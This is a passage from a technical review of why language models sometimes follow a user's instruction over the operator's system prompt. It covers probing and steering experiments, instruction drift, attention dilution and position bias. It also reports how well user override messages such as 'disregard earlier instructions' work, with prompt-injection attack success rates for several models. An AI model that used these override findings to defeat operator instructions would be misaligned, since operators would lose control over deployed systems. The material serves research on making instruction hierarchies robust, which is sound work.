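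Moving an instruction to the system prompt changes its marker and also puts more tokens between it and the task, whereas in condition D the two instructions are next to each other. The channel effect therefore reflects both role and layout, and a negative score could be partly due to layout. The baseline can also vary for good reasons. A model that had learned to favor the later of two equal-ranking instructions, as OpenAI intends, would rarely follow the first one in condition D, so even moderate compliance in condition C would give it a positive score.

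Phrasing made a large difference for some models. A user message telling the model to disregard earlier instructions cut compliance with the system prompt to 0.02 or less on both Llama models, but caused no comparable drop in the three models that favored the system prompt. Stating the system prompt's authority more forcefully raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

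Differences in training could plausibly explain this spread, but the benchmark can't isolate them because the models also differ in size, age and chat template. Within the Gemma-4 family, the channel effect grew with size. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a strongly negative effect while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b had a positive one. Comparing one model before and after hierarchy training, as Guo and colleagues did, gives cleaner evidence.

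### Reading the outcome inside Llama-3.1-8B

Balp-Straffon and colleagues next asked whether the winner is visible inside the model before it replies. They took Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream at the last input token and trained linear probes to predict which instruction the reply would follow. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors before replies that follow the system prompt and the user, the simplest probe uses the direction between them, and a second one corrects it for how the vectors vary within each group:

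$$\theta_{\text{diff}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{mm}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance. The simple probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The corrected probe reached 0.97, and a third, based on logistic regression, reached 0.92.

Much of this prediction is possible without looking inside the model. Some instructions nearly always win, so a classifier given only the pair of instructions, their order and their phrasing styles scored 0.80. The probe improved on that baseline, scoring 0.97. With shuffled labels, its score fell to chance.

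Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the result as a readable arbitration signal in a model that usually follows the user. That is accurate, but the probe only predicts which instruction will win and doesn't detect a belief that the operator should win. A model about to answer in English instead of Spanish must differ internally in some way that leads to English words, whether or not it has registered who gave which instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues themselves say that high accuracy was to be expected.

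Results on two other models also suggest that the signal isn't a general representation of authority. The best probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.951, but it read the vectors at the last generated token, when the reply was complete. The best on gpt-oss-20b scored 0.930 at the first generated token, when the reply was under way. Probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another averaged only 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss.

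### Changing the outcome inside Llama-3.1-8B

A stronger test is to change the model's vectors and see whether the reply changes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four directions, and added the result $v$ to the residual stream during generation:

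$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

They counted only coherent replies, because strong steering can make a model repeat itself endlessly. With $\alpha = 7$, the system compliance rate rose from 0.132 to 0.530. No single conflict's direction did nearly as well. The direction that best separated the two outcomes in the data gave a rate of only 0.156, so a probe can predict the reply very accurately and still work poorly for changing it.

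Splitting the results by who gave which instruction weakens the evidence that steering restored a preference for the operator. For lists and opening words, steering worked whichever instruction the operator gave. For the other two conflicts, it worked in only one arrangement. Compliance reached 0.85 when the operator asked for plain text and the user for JSON, but stayed near zero when the roles were reversed. It reached 0.95 when the operator asked for present tense, but stayed near zero when the operator asked for past tense. One explanation is that the added vector pushed replies away from JSON and the past tense, whoever had asked for them.

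The score for present tense may also be too high. Some steered replies switched to the future tense, and the checking program, which mainly looked for past-tense verbs, counted them as present. Balp-Straffon and colleagues give an example of this, and others in which the reply followed the operator's format but its content got worse.

The experiment does show that changing one layer can reverse the outcome of some conflicts without retraining. But it covers one model and four conflicts about format and style. It is unknown whether the method would help with conflicts about meaning or safety.

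### Authority in words and authority in markers

Zeng shows that Llama-3.1-8B favors one instruction over another when the authority behind them is stated in words. Besides the majority and minority views mentioned earlier, Zeng compared instructions attributed to a chief executive and an intern, and to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, again with both instructions in the user's message. If the model had no such preference, we could learn little about roles from its failure to obey the operator.

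The two instructions pushed the next token in opposite directions in 16.42% of majority–minority conflicts, and more often in system–user conflicts. In those cases, the higher-ranked instruction won 71.74% of the time in majority–minority conflicts but only 10.92% of the time in system–user ones. By this measure, the model detected the conflict between operator and user more often but rarely resolved it in the operator's favor.

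This fits the training explanation well, because base models learn from text full of people deferring to experts, employers and majorities, whereas role markers get their meaning mostly from post-training. But it also fits the misreading explanation, because the model may never have represented the system marker as a sign of authority.

Linear probes give some support to both interpretations. From the early layers onward, they could predict which side Llama would follow. The direction for system–user conflicts was nearly unrelated to the directions for the three social conflicts, so the model apparently doesn't treat the operator the way it treats a boss or an expert.

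Zeng tried to transfer the social preference by adding a vector, the average state in majority–minority conflicts minus the average state in system–user conflicts. The test question asked for the capital of China, and the operator and user disagreed over whether the answer should be very short or long. Adding the vector more strongly shortened the answer whether the operator or the user had asked for brevity. The results for JSON and past tense were similarly lopsided, in that steering seemed to promote one kind of output more than obedience to one role. The case study was small, and a random vector sometimes shortened the answers too.

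### What post-training changes in the network

Post-training could build new mechanisms for settling conflicts or adjust those the base model already has. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They tested conflicts between a claim in the prompt and a fact stored in the model's weights, not conflicts between system prompts and user text. For example, one prompt said that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the model had to choose between basketball and football.

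They scored every attention head by how strongly a small change in its output would move the model from one answer to the other. They then compared the top heads of each base model with those of its tuned version, using the overlap

$$J = \frac{|H_{\text{base}} \cap H_{\text{tuned}}|}{|H_{\text{base}} \cup H_{\text{tuned}}|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets. If two lists of ten heads share eight, $J$ is $8/12 = 0.67$. The measured overlap was between 0.60 and 0.82, far above chance. The most important connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly reweights existing heads.

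The reweighting accompanied a large change in behavior. When a single short sentence stated the false fact, the base Llama model followed it 67.5% of the time and the tuned one 26.3%. The other two pairs showed similar drops. Suppressing the five heads that most promoted the prompt's version of the fact reduced the base models' use of it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in the late layers made almost no difference. So these heads affect the outcome, and mostly the same heads matter before and after tuning.

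If hierarchy training works similarly, a model's choice between operator and user might depend on how strongly it uses heads it already had as a base model. This is only an analogy, because the study involved no conflict between roles. The effect of tuning can also be narrow. In the same study, when a longer, more convincing passage stated the false fact, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time, nearly as often as the base models.

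### How well current models do

Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and deployed models now resist overrides much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin, who work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in *IH-Benchmark* (2026). Developers also publish their own results, as OpenAI did in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

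| Source | Model | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley and colleagues | Average of 32 | System against user | 84.6% compliance |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | System or developer against user | 99.99% resisted |
| McCauley and colleagues | Average of 32 | User against tool output | 69.6% compliance |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | User against third-party content | 99.79% resisted |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | User against third-party content | 8.5% attack success in 15 attempts |
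| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | User against third-party content | 2.0% attack success in 15 attempts |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | User against web content | 0% attack success in 129 browser scenarios |

Only the top two rows concern an operator whose user asks for something the system prompt rules out. Their scores differ partly because the 84.6% is an average over strong and weak models. Overall scores, which combine both boundaries, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI's test also used automated attacks from the same program that supplies attacks for its training. The 99.99% score on those attacks may not predict how the model responds to an ordinary user who politely asks for English.

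Some failures in the independent benchmark aren't overrides in the usual sense. In one type of test, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". A model that uses the word may have done so by mistake, rather than by giving the user's text priority over the system prompt.

The two results for 15 attempts come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, but they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's report and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the attacks or settings must have differed. Each developer did show progress by its own measure. Scores fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's report, and from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's.

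McCauley and colleagues found that a model that does well at one boundary doesn't necessarily do well at the other. Several models were also better at resisting unauthorized tool actions than at resisting injected instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. We'd expect this if developers train hardest against the most harmful failures, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

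*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested system prompts against conflicting user requests in models that accept both text and images. Models that followed system prompts well in text did not reliably do so with images, even when the conflict had the same structure. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect also depended on how the user phrased the override. The paper suggests that current safeguards respond more to the form of the user's message than to whether it actually conflicts with the system prompt.

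## Whether length and position put the system prompt at a disadvantage

However well a developer trains a model to prefer the operator's instructions, the model still reads the system prompt through the same softmax as the rest of the conversation. As the conversation grows, the system prompt stays the same length and remains at the start, while the user's latest message, which may be short, comes right before the reply. The system prompt's shrinking share of the text and its distance from the reply could each put the operator at a disadvantage unrelated to authority.

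### Dilution

If an attention head gives every token the same score, a span's share of attention is simply its share of the tokens. A 200-token system prompt then gets 20% of the weight in a sequence of 1,000 tokens and 2% in one of 10,000. This is dilution. To offset it, the head has to score the system tokens higher than the rest. With $n$ tokens in total, $n_S$ of them in the system prompt, and a lead of $c$ points for each system token,

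$$A_S = \frac{n_S\,e^{c}}{n_S\,e^{c} + (n - n_S)}$$

Setting $A_S$ to 20% gives $c = \ln\frac{n - n_S}{4 n_S}$.

| Tokens in the sequence | Share under uniform attention | Lead needed to keep 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 4.8 |

Ten times as much text costs the system prompt a little over two points of score. That isn't much, since the counter-instruction in the earlier worked example led the system prompt by two points on content alone. But the lead has to keep growing. A head with a fixed lead of 2.5 would hold 20% at 10,000 tokens and only 2.4% at 100,000. (The 20% is just an illustration, and a model may need far less to follow an instruction.)

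### Instruction drift

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether chatbots stop following their system prompts as a conversation goes on, a failure they called instruction drift. They had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds, with one playing the user and the other acting as the chatbot under test. For each round, they replaced the simulated user's message with a probe question, and a short program scored the chatbot's answer from 0 to 1. One of their 100 system prompts was "Always reply in French." Its probe asked what the chatbot would do in London as a tourist, and the program returned the probability that the answer was in French.

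In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the copy playing the chatbot followed its system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the system prompt of the copy playing the user, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. The drift remained when the simulated user had no system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its score still fell by about 10%. Both models date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current chatbots.

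These results concern the boundary between system prompt and user text, though drift isn't quite the same as an override, since the simulated user didn't ask for English. But some probes did tempt the chatbot to break its instruction. One was a question about its most disappointing experience, when its system prompt required constant joy.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention decay, a fall in the system prompt's share of attention. They tracked this share in one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. It stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next one. Simple dilution would instead cause a smooth decline with every new token, no matter who wrote it. The pattern suggests that the reply's tokens added little to the softmax denominator and the user's tokens added a lot.

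Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that drift and decay occur together. Even that is not fully established, because they measured drift in a model with 70 billion parameters and attention in a single head of a much smaller one. They also compared LLaMA2-7B before and after training on human feedback. The trained version gave the system prompt more attention, but the prompt's share still fell from turn to turn.

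### The geometric account

To explain the plateaus and drops, Li and colleagues treat each token's vector as an arrow and assume that the system prompt's arrows point in similar directions, within a narrow convex cone. Adding arrows from such a cone, in any positive amounts, gives another arrow in the cone. An attention head similarly adds up values with positive weights. If the value and output matrices also keep arrows inside the cone, everything the model generates from the system prompt stays there, so the chatbot's own replies don't dilute the prompt.

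The user's tokens can point in any direction, so adding them widens the cone. Li and colleagues use the old cone's volume divided by the new one's as a stand-in for the system prompt's share of attention. If the user's tokens raise the number of dimensions from $d_1$ to $d_2$, this ratio shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{d_2 - d_1}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets how far an arrow may stray from the cone.

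The account fits the picture, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, and the ratio of volumes it uses isn't an attention weight. Li and colleagues also prove that random user tokens eventually widen the cone to fill the whole space, but the proof requires at least $4D$ tokens, where $D$ is the length of the vectors. For LLaMA2-chat-70B that is about 33,000 tokens, eight times as many as the model can read at once.

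### Split-softmax

If the system prompt loses attention, an obvious remedy is to give some back. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this in every head while the model runs. It raises the system prompt's share to a power $k$ between 0 and 1 and scales down the other weights to make room:

$$A_S' = A_S^{\,k}, \qquad A_{\text{rest}}' = 1 - A_S^{\,k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 2% becomes 14%. The first change is the same as adding 1.4 to each system token's score and the second is the same as adding 2.1, so the correction gets stronger as the share falls. The system tokens' weights relative to each other don't change.

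The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. All three methods made the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at equal drops in test score. Split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions as the other two.

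The best method depended on the round. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but fell behind it later. If lost attention were the whole problem, we'd expect a method that restores it to do best in the later rounds. Repetition also puts a new copy of the instruction close to the reply, which might matter as much as the total share of attention the instruction gets.

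### Measuring what is left of a prompt

The share of attention a prompt receives is only an indirect sign of its influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, instead examines how much of a prompt remains in the residual stream.

The method is to run a model on two different prompts, $x$ and $x'$, each followed by the same text $c$. After $t$ tokens of that text, any difference between the two runs must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset:

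$$\Delta_l(t) = h_l(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_l(x \circ c,\, t)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $\circ$ joins the prompt to the text. The two prompts in each pair differed by one word, in phrasing, in language or completely, and the shared text came from Wikipedia. Xiang averaged the offset over several texts to find the part that didn't depend on the text, then fitted a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, to its size. An exponent of 1 matches simple dilution, in which ten times as much text leaves a tenth of the offset.

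| Model | Last-layer exponent, untrained | Last-layer exponent, trained | Left after ten times as much text, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.66 | 22% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.58 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.55 | 28% |

Beyond the first few layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7, so the offset faded more slowly than dilution alone would suggest. It also faded faster than in networks with random weights, which is surprising because one might expect training to help a model retain its prompt. The exponent hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, it was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change.

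Relays through later tokens explain part of this. In untrained Pythia-160m, relays carried 73% to 97% of the late offset from the second layer on, and the relayed part barely faded in the deeper layers. After training, the relays lose some of what they carry. The direct and relayed parts also partly cancel each other in the trained model, so Xiang treats only their sum as reliable.

Coherent text also made the prompt fade faster. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia text, the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-1b fell by 0.09 to 0.18. This may be because coherent text gives the deep layers something more relevant to attend to, but Xiang hasn't tested that explanation.

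### The 1/t bound

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. Suppose the scores that a query gives to its keys span at most $\Delta_s$ points from lowest to highest. No token can then get more than $e^{\Delta_s}$ times its uniform weight, so the prompt's share is at most

$$A_S \le \frac{n_S\,e^{\Delta_s}}{n_S + t}$$

The next step follows the offset through the layers. Let $\delta_l(i)$ be its size at the $i$-th token after the prompt, and $\bar{\delta}_l(i)$ the average of that size over the first $i$ tokens. Then

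$$\delta_l(i) \le \kappa_1\,\frac{n_S}{i} + \kappa_2\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + \kappa_3\,\delta_{l-1}(i)$$

The three terms are what the token reads from the prompt itself, what it picks up by relay from the tokens since the prompt, and what it already carried. The constants $\kappa_1$, $\kappa_2$ and $\kappa_3$ depend on the network's weights. In the first layer only the first term is present, and it falls like $1/i$. Averaging a quantity that falls like $1/i$ gives one that falls like $(\ln i)/i$, so every further layer of relay adds at most one logarithm. After $L$ layers,

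$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{n_S\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

In a long enough sequence, the offset therefore shrinks towards zero at a rate close to $1/t$. The proof covers most current architectures, provided that the vectors entering layer normalisation don't shrink to zero. Xiang checked this condition on sample texts.

The bound is informative only when $t$ is much larger than $n_S\,e^{\Delta_s}$. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical spread of scores was 17 to 18 points, and $e^{17}$ is about 24 million. For a 200-token prompt, that means sequences of several billion tokens, while Xiang's longest had about 2,000. The bound's logarithms alone come to about $10^{14}$ for a 12-layer model at 1,000 tokens. Xiang says that the bound doesn't predict the exponents measured in trained models. A 17-point spread is also more than wide enough for a trained head to produce the 2.5-point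 lead in the dilution table.

### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang cancelled it. When a later token read the prompt, Xiang added

$$s \ln\frac{n}{n_S}$$

to the scores of the prompt's tokens (all but the first), where $n$ is the number of tokens so far. With $s = 1$ this exactly offsets the shrinking share under uniform attention. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the Wikipedia text. The table shows the last-layer exponents for trained Pythia-160m, with the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

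| Strength $s$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | | 0.65 | |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

In the untrained network, the full boost cut the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06, which almost stopped the fading. Tuning the boost separately for each head did the same for the trained network but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that the fading in these networks requires dilution.

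The control weakens that conclusion somewhat. In layer 6, boosting the prompt at full strength lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.11, and boosting the control text lowered it to 0.34, about half as much. Xiang plausibly suggests that the control text, which comes right after the prompt, has already absorbed some of its content. A more general worry is that a strong enough boost can offset a decline whatever its cause.

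Most of these experiments used small models without chat training and short prompts without role markers, so they don't test the system prompt's authority. In the exception, which closely resembles the French conversation, Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% without a boost to 94% with $s = 0.5$. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost of the same average size did as well. Boosting also raised the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to at least 56%.

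Xiang then ran eight-turn conversations in which the user wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, 90% of the first replies were in French, compared with between 81% and 87% of the later ones. Boosting the prompt seemed to help, but with only 32 conversations per condition, Xiang calls the differences trends. The drift was mild, even though the model was small and the user wrote in English every turn.

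The text of a conversation can preserve an instruction that the residual stream has mostly lost. When models wrote freely from prompts in different languages, a classifier could identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of text after 512 tokens, with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.84. It couldn't detect changes in the prompt's detail, phrasing or genre. If a system prompt asks for French, the first French sentences make more French likely, so earlier replies can keep the model following the instruction. But once the model has switched to English, its English replies make more English likely, which works against the operator.

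### Why early text has an advantage too

However, the causal mask gives early text an advantage that builds up over the layers, as *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Every later token can read the first token directly. From the second layer on, it also gets some of the first token's content through the vectors of other tokens that have already read it.

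The arithmetic is easy to follow with three tokens and uniform attention. The third token reads all three equally, the second reads the first two, and the first reads only itself. In one layer, each token contributes a third of what the third token reads. In the next, the first token's contribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 61\%$$

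and after three layers it is 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions this goes on until the first token accounts for everything. They also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from one of eight places, with the right answer equally likely to be in each. The networks favored earlier places, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

Their theorem covers attention alone. Real models also have a residual stream. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add it by mixing the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every token where it is:

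$$R = (1 - \lambda)\,I + \lambda A$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of attention relative to the residual stream. In the three-token example, setting it to one half changes the result a good deal:

| Contribution to the third token after three layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Half attention, half residual stream | 45.3% | 25.1% | 29.6% |

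The profile is now U-shaped, with the middle token contributing least. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the causal mask favors early text, while the residual stream favors recent text, as does any position encoding that gives nearby tokens more weight.

They compared this theory with ten real models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, mostly on inputs of 256 tokens. They measured a token's influence by how much a small change to its starting vector changed the probability of the predicted next word. Tokens at the start and end of the input typically had the most influence. They scored the theory by how far its predicted influence would have to move along the sequence to match the measured influence. With $\lambda$ estimated separately for each layer, the average distance was 9% of the sequence. It was 62% for attention alone and 60% for a fixed half-and-half mix, which gives attention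 too much weight for a model with dozens of layers.

If this result carries over to conversations, the system prompt and the user's latest message are both in fairly good positions, and the earlier turns, in the middle, are in the worst. But the inputs were ordinary web text, and a token can influence the next word without the model following the instruction it belongs to. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

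The later sentences of a long system prompt also benefit less, because they are further from the start. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that putting a few general sentences before the key instruction weakened it.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks look like another advantage for early text, since the sink is usually the first token. Wu and colleagues trace this to the same cause. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, as Lee (2025) also stresses in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. No layer can therefore cut off the first token completely, and it is the only token whose content can reach every position. Earlier experiments support this explanation. When each token can read only a window of recent text, the sink stays on the first token of the whole sequence rather than moving to the first token of each window. When all tokens can read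 an entire opening section, sinks appear throughout that section.

However, a sink passes on little content, so attention to it does little to help the model follow the operator's rule. When the first token is a special start marker, that attention goes to a token that contains nothing about French. In a model without such a marker, the first token of the prompt can become the sink, which raises the system prompt's measured share of attention without increasing its influence.

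Attention sinks don't seem to initially cause the prompt to fade, either. In Pythia-160m, the fading began within roughly the first billion tokens of training, but the first token still drew almost no attention after about two billion.

### How rotary encoding can favor nearby text

Llama, Qwen and many other models encode position by rotating queries and keys. Rotary encoding splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle $\theta$ for every token of position. A query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ have then turned by different amounts, and only the difference affects the score. For one pair,

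$$s_{ij} \propto \cos\bigl(\phi - (i - j)\,\theta\bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between query and key before the rotation. If they start out aligned, $\phi$ is zero, and the score is highest for nearby tokens.

How quickly the cosine falls depends on $\theta$, which differs between pairs. The slowest pairs turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so their cosine is 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000. If such a pair contributed 5 points to a score at close range, it would contribute 2.3 fewer at 10,000 tokens, which has about the same effect as tenfold dilution. A pair that turns a hundred times faster loses the same amount within 100 tokens, and its contribution then turns negative and later positive again.

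Rotary encoding can favor nearby text but doesn't have to. For example, a head that learns a $\phi$ of 0.1 for the slowest pair gets its best match 1,000 tokens back. Wu and colleagues prove a steady decline with distance only for queries and keys that start out nearly aligned and rotate slowly. In their small networks, rotary encoding reduced the advantage of early text, though less than an explicit penalty for distance did.

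In Xiang's data, attention to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B fell like $1/t$ on average but swung about 30% above and below that curve. Xiang suspects that the rotary encoding causes these swings but hasn't shown it.

### Whether drift levels off

If these forces partly balance, drift might eventually stop growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that it does. They gave models fixed constraints, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, and then eight turns of increasingly conflicting requests, such as to be more conversational. They defined drift at each turn as the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. Drift fluctuated around a level specific to each model, about 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 15.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and didn't keep rising.

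They found a similar pattern when models played customers with a goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means that high drift tends to fall back towards $D^*$. Reminding LLaMA-3.1-8B of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered its $D^*$ from 20.4 to 17.6.

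The result about reminders is the more useful one. A negative $b$ is weak evidence of a stabilizing force, because in noisy data an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one even without such a force. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also isn't the same as disobedience, and a model that was far from GPT-4.1 at the start can have a flat curve without following its instructions well.

Eight turns are also too few to tell a stable level from slow fading. With turns of equal length and an exponent of 0.6, the prompt offset would shrink by 34% from the first turn to the second, but by only 8% from the seventh to the eighth. In a noisy plot, that slowdown would look like a plateau. The study also tests later requests against earlier goals more than it tests users against operators.

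### One short message

Dilution is a reasonable explanation for instructions that fade over a long conversation. Li and colleagues observed this fading, Xiang measured something like it inside small models, and in both studies extra attention to the prompt helped. But dilution doesn't explain how one short message can override the system prompt.

At the start of a conversation, dilution favors the operator. If a 30-token request to reply in English follows a 200-token system prompt, uniform attention gives the system prompt 87% of the weight. In the earlier worked example, the user's message was 60 tokens long with and without the counter-instruction, so length did not cause the fall in the system prompt's share.

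Neutral text also weakens a head's output without reversing it. If we add 10,000 neutral tokens with score 0 to that example, the system prompt's share drops to 0.5% and the counter-instruction's to 1.6%, so the head still leans towards English, but 38 times more weakly. Dilution can therefore let other heads or the model's defaults determine the language, but it can't turn a preference for French into one for English.

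Position is harder to rule out, since the user's request is always nearer to the reply than the system prompt is. But the slowest rotary pairs barely turn across 200 tokens, and early text has its own advantage. Balp-Straffon and colleagues put the system prompt first for almost every model, with no long conversation before the request, yet their same-channel control gave opposite results for different models. If the order of the text put the system prompt at a disadvantage, it should have affected all the models in roughly the same way.

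Length could still make an override easier. In a real conversation, an English-speaking user keeps adding English after the system prompt, so the text in between isn't neutral. The rule about French also gets further away, while a new request for English is always close. A short message that fails at the first turn might therefore succeed at the fiftieth, but none of these studies made that comparison.

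## Whether attention weight measures influence

Researchers have studied dilution, instruction drift and the distraction effect largely by measuring shares of attention. A share measures how much weight a head gives to some text, but the text's effect on the reply also depends on its value vectors.

Later layers can also cancel what a head has written. If a head pushes the residual stream towards English and a feed-forward network then pushes it back by the same amount, the request has no effect on the reply, but the attention weights don't change. Attention weights can also understate influence. If the rule about French has been copied into later tokens, a head can pick it up from them while giving the system prompt almost no weight.

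### An older dispute

Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) tested attention in recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a text word by word. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For one negative review, two very different sets of weights gave the same prediction, although one gave the most weight to "waste" and the other to "was".

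Attention probably tracked influence poorly in large part because a recurrent network blends each word with its neighbours before it computes attention. In simpler networks that processed every word separately, the correlation between attention and the prediction's sensitivity to each word was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network on the same reviews. A transformer blends information across tokens at every layer, so we should expect the same problem there.

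Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without changing the part of the network that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be *an* explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They took the weights from a trained model and gave them to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, compared with 0.863 when all words had equal weight and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while distributing attention differently. The ordinary weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. On one set of medical records, however, the alternative weights did just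 as well.

### Correcting for the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output:

$$\lVert \alpha_j\, W_O v_j \rVert = \alpha_j\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

They tested this on BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. Its attention heads put a lot of weight on the special token that separates passages, but that token contributed little. The more weight it received, the shorter the vector it passed on tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight.

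This correction identifies attention sinks, but a length has no sign, so it doesn't show which way a token pushes the output. In the worked example, a token that pushes towards French and one that pushes towards English both have value vectors of length 1. A long vector might also have no effect on the choice between "La" and "The". The signed calculation that Zeng applied to Llama-3.1-8B solves both problems, though it counts only a token's direct effect on the next word.

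### Tracing attention through the layers

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied how information from different words mixes across a transformer's layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured a word's importance by replacing it with a blank token and recording how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between importance and attention weight was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

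Their first remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$, mixes that with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_2 \bar{A}_1, \qquad \bar{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Rollout raised the last layer's correlation to 0.71, and a second method, attention flow, gave a similar 0.70. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry no more than its smallest weight. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 counts for 0.1 in rollout and up to 0.2 in flow.

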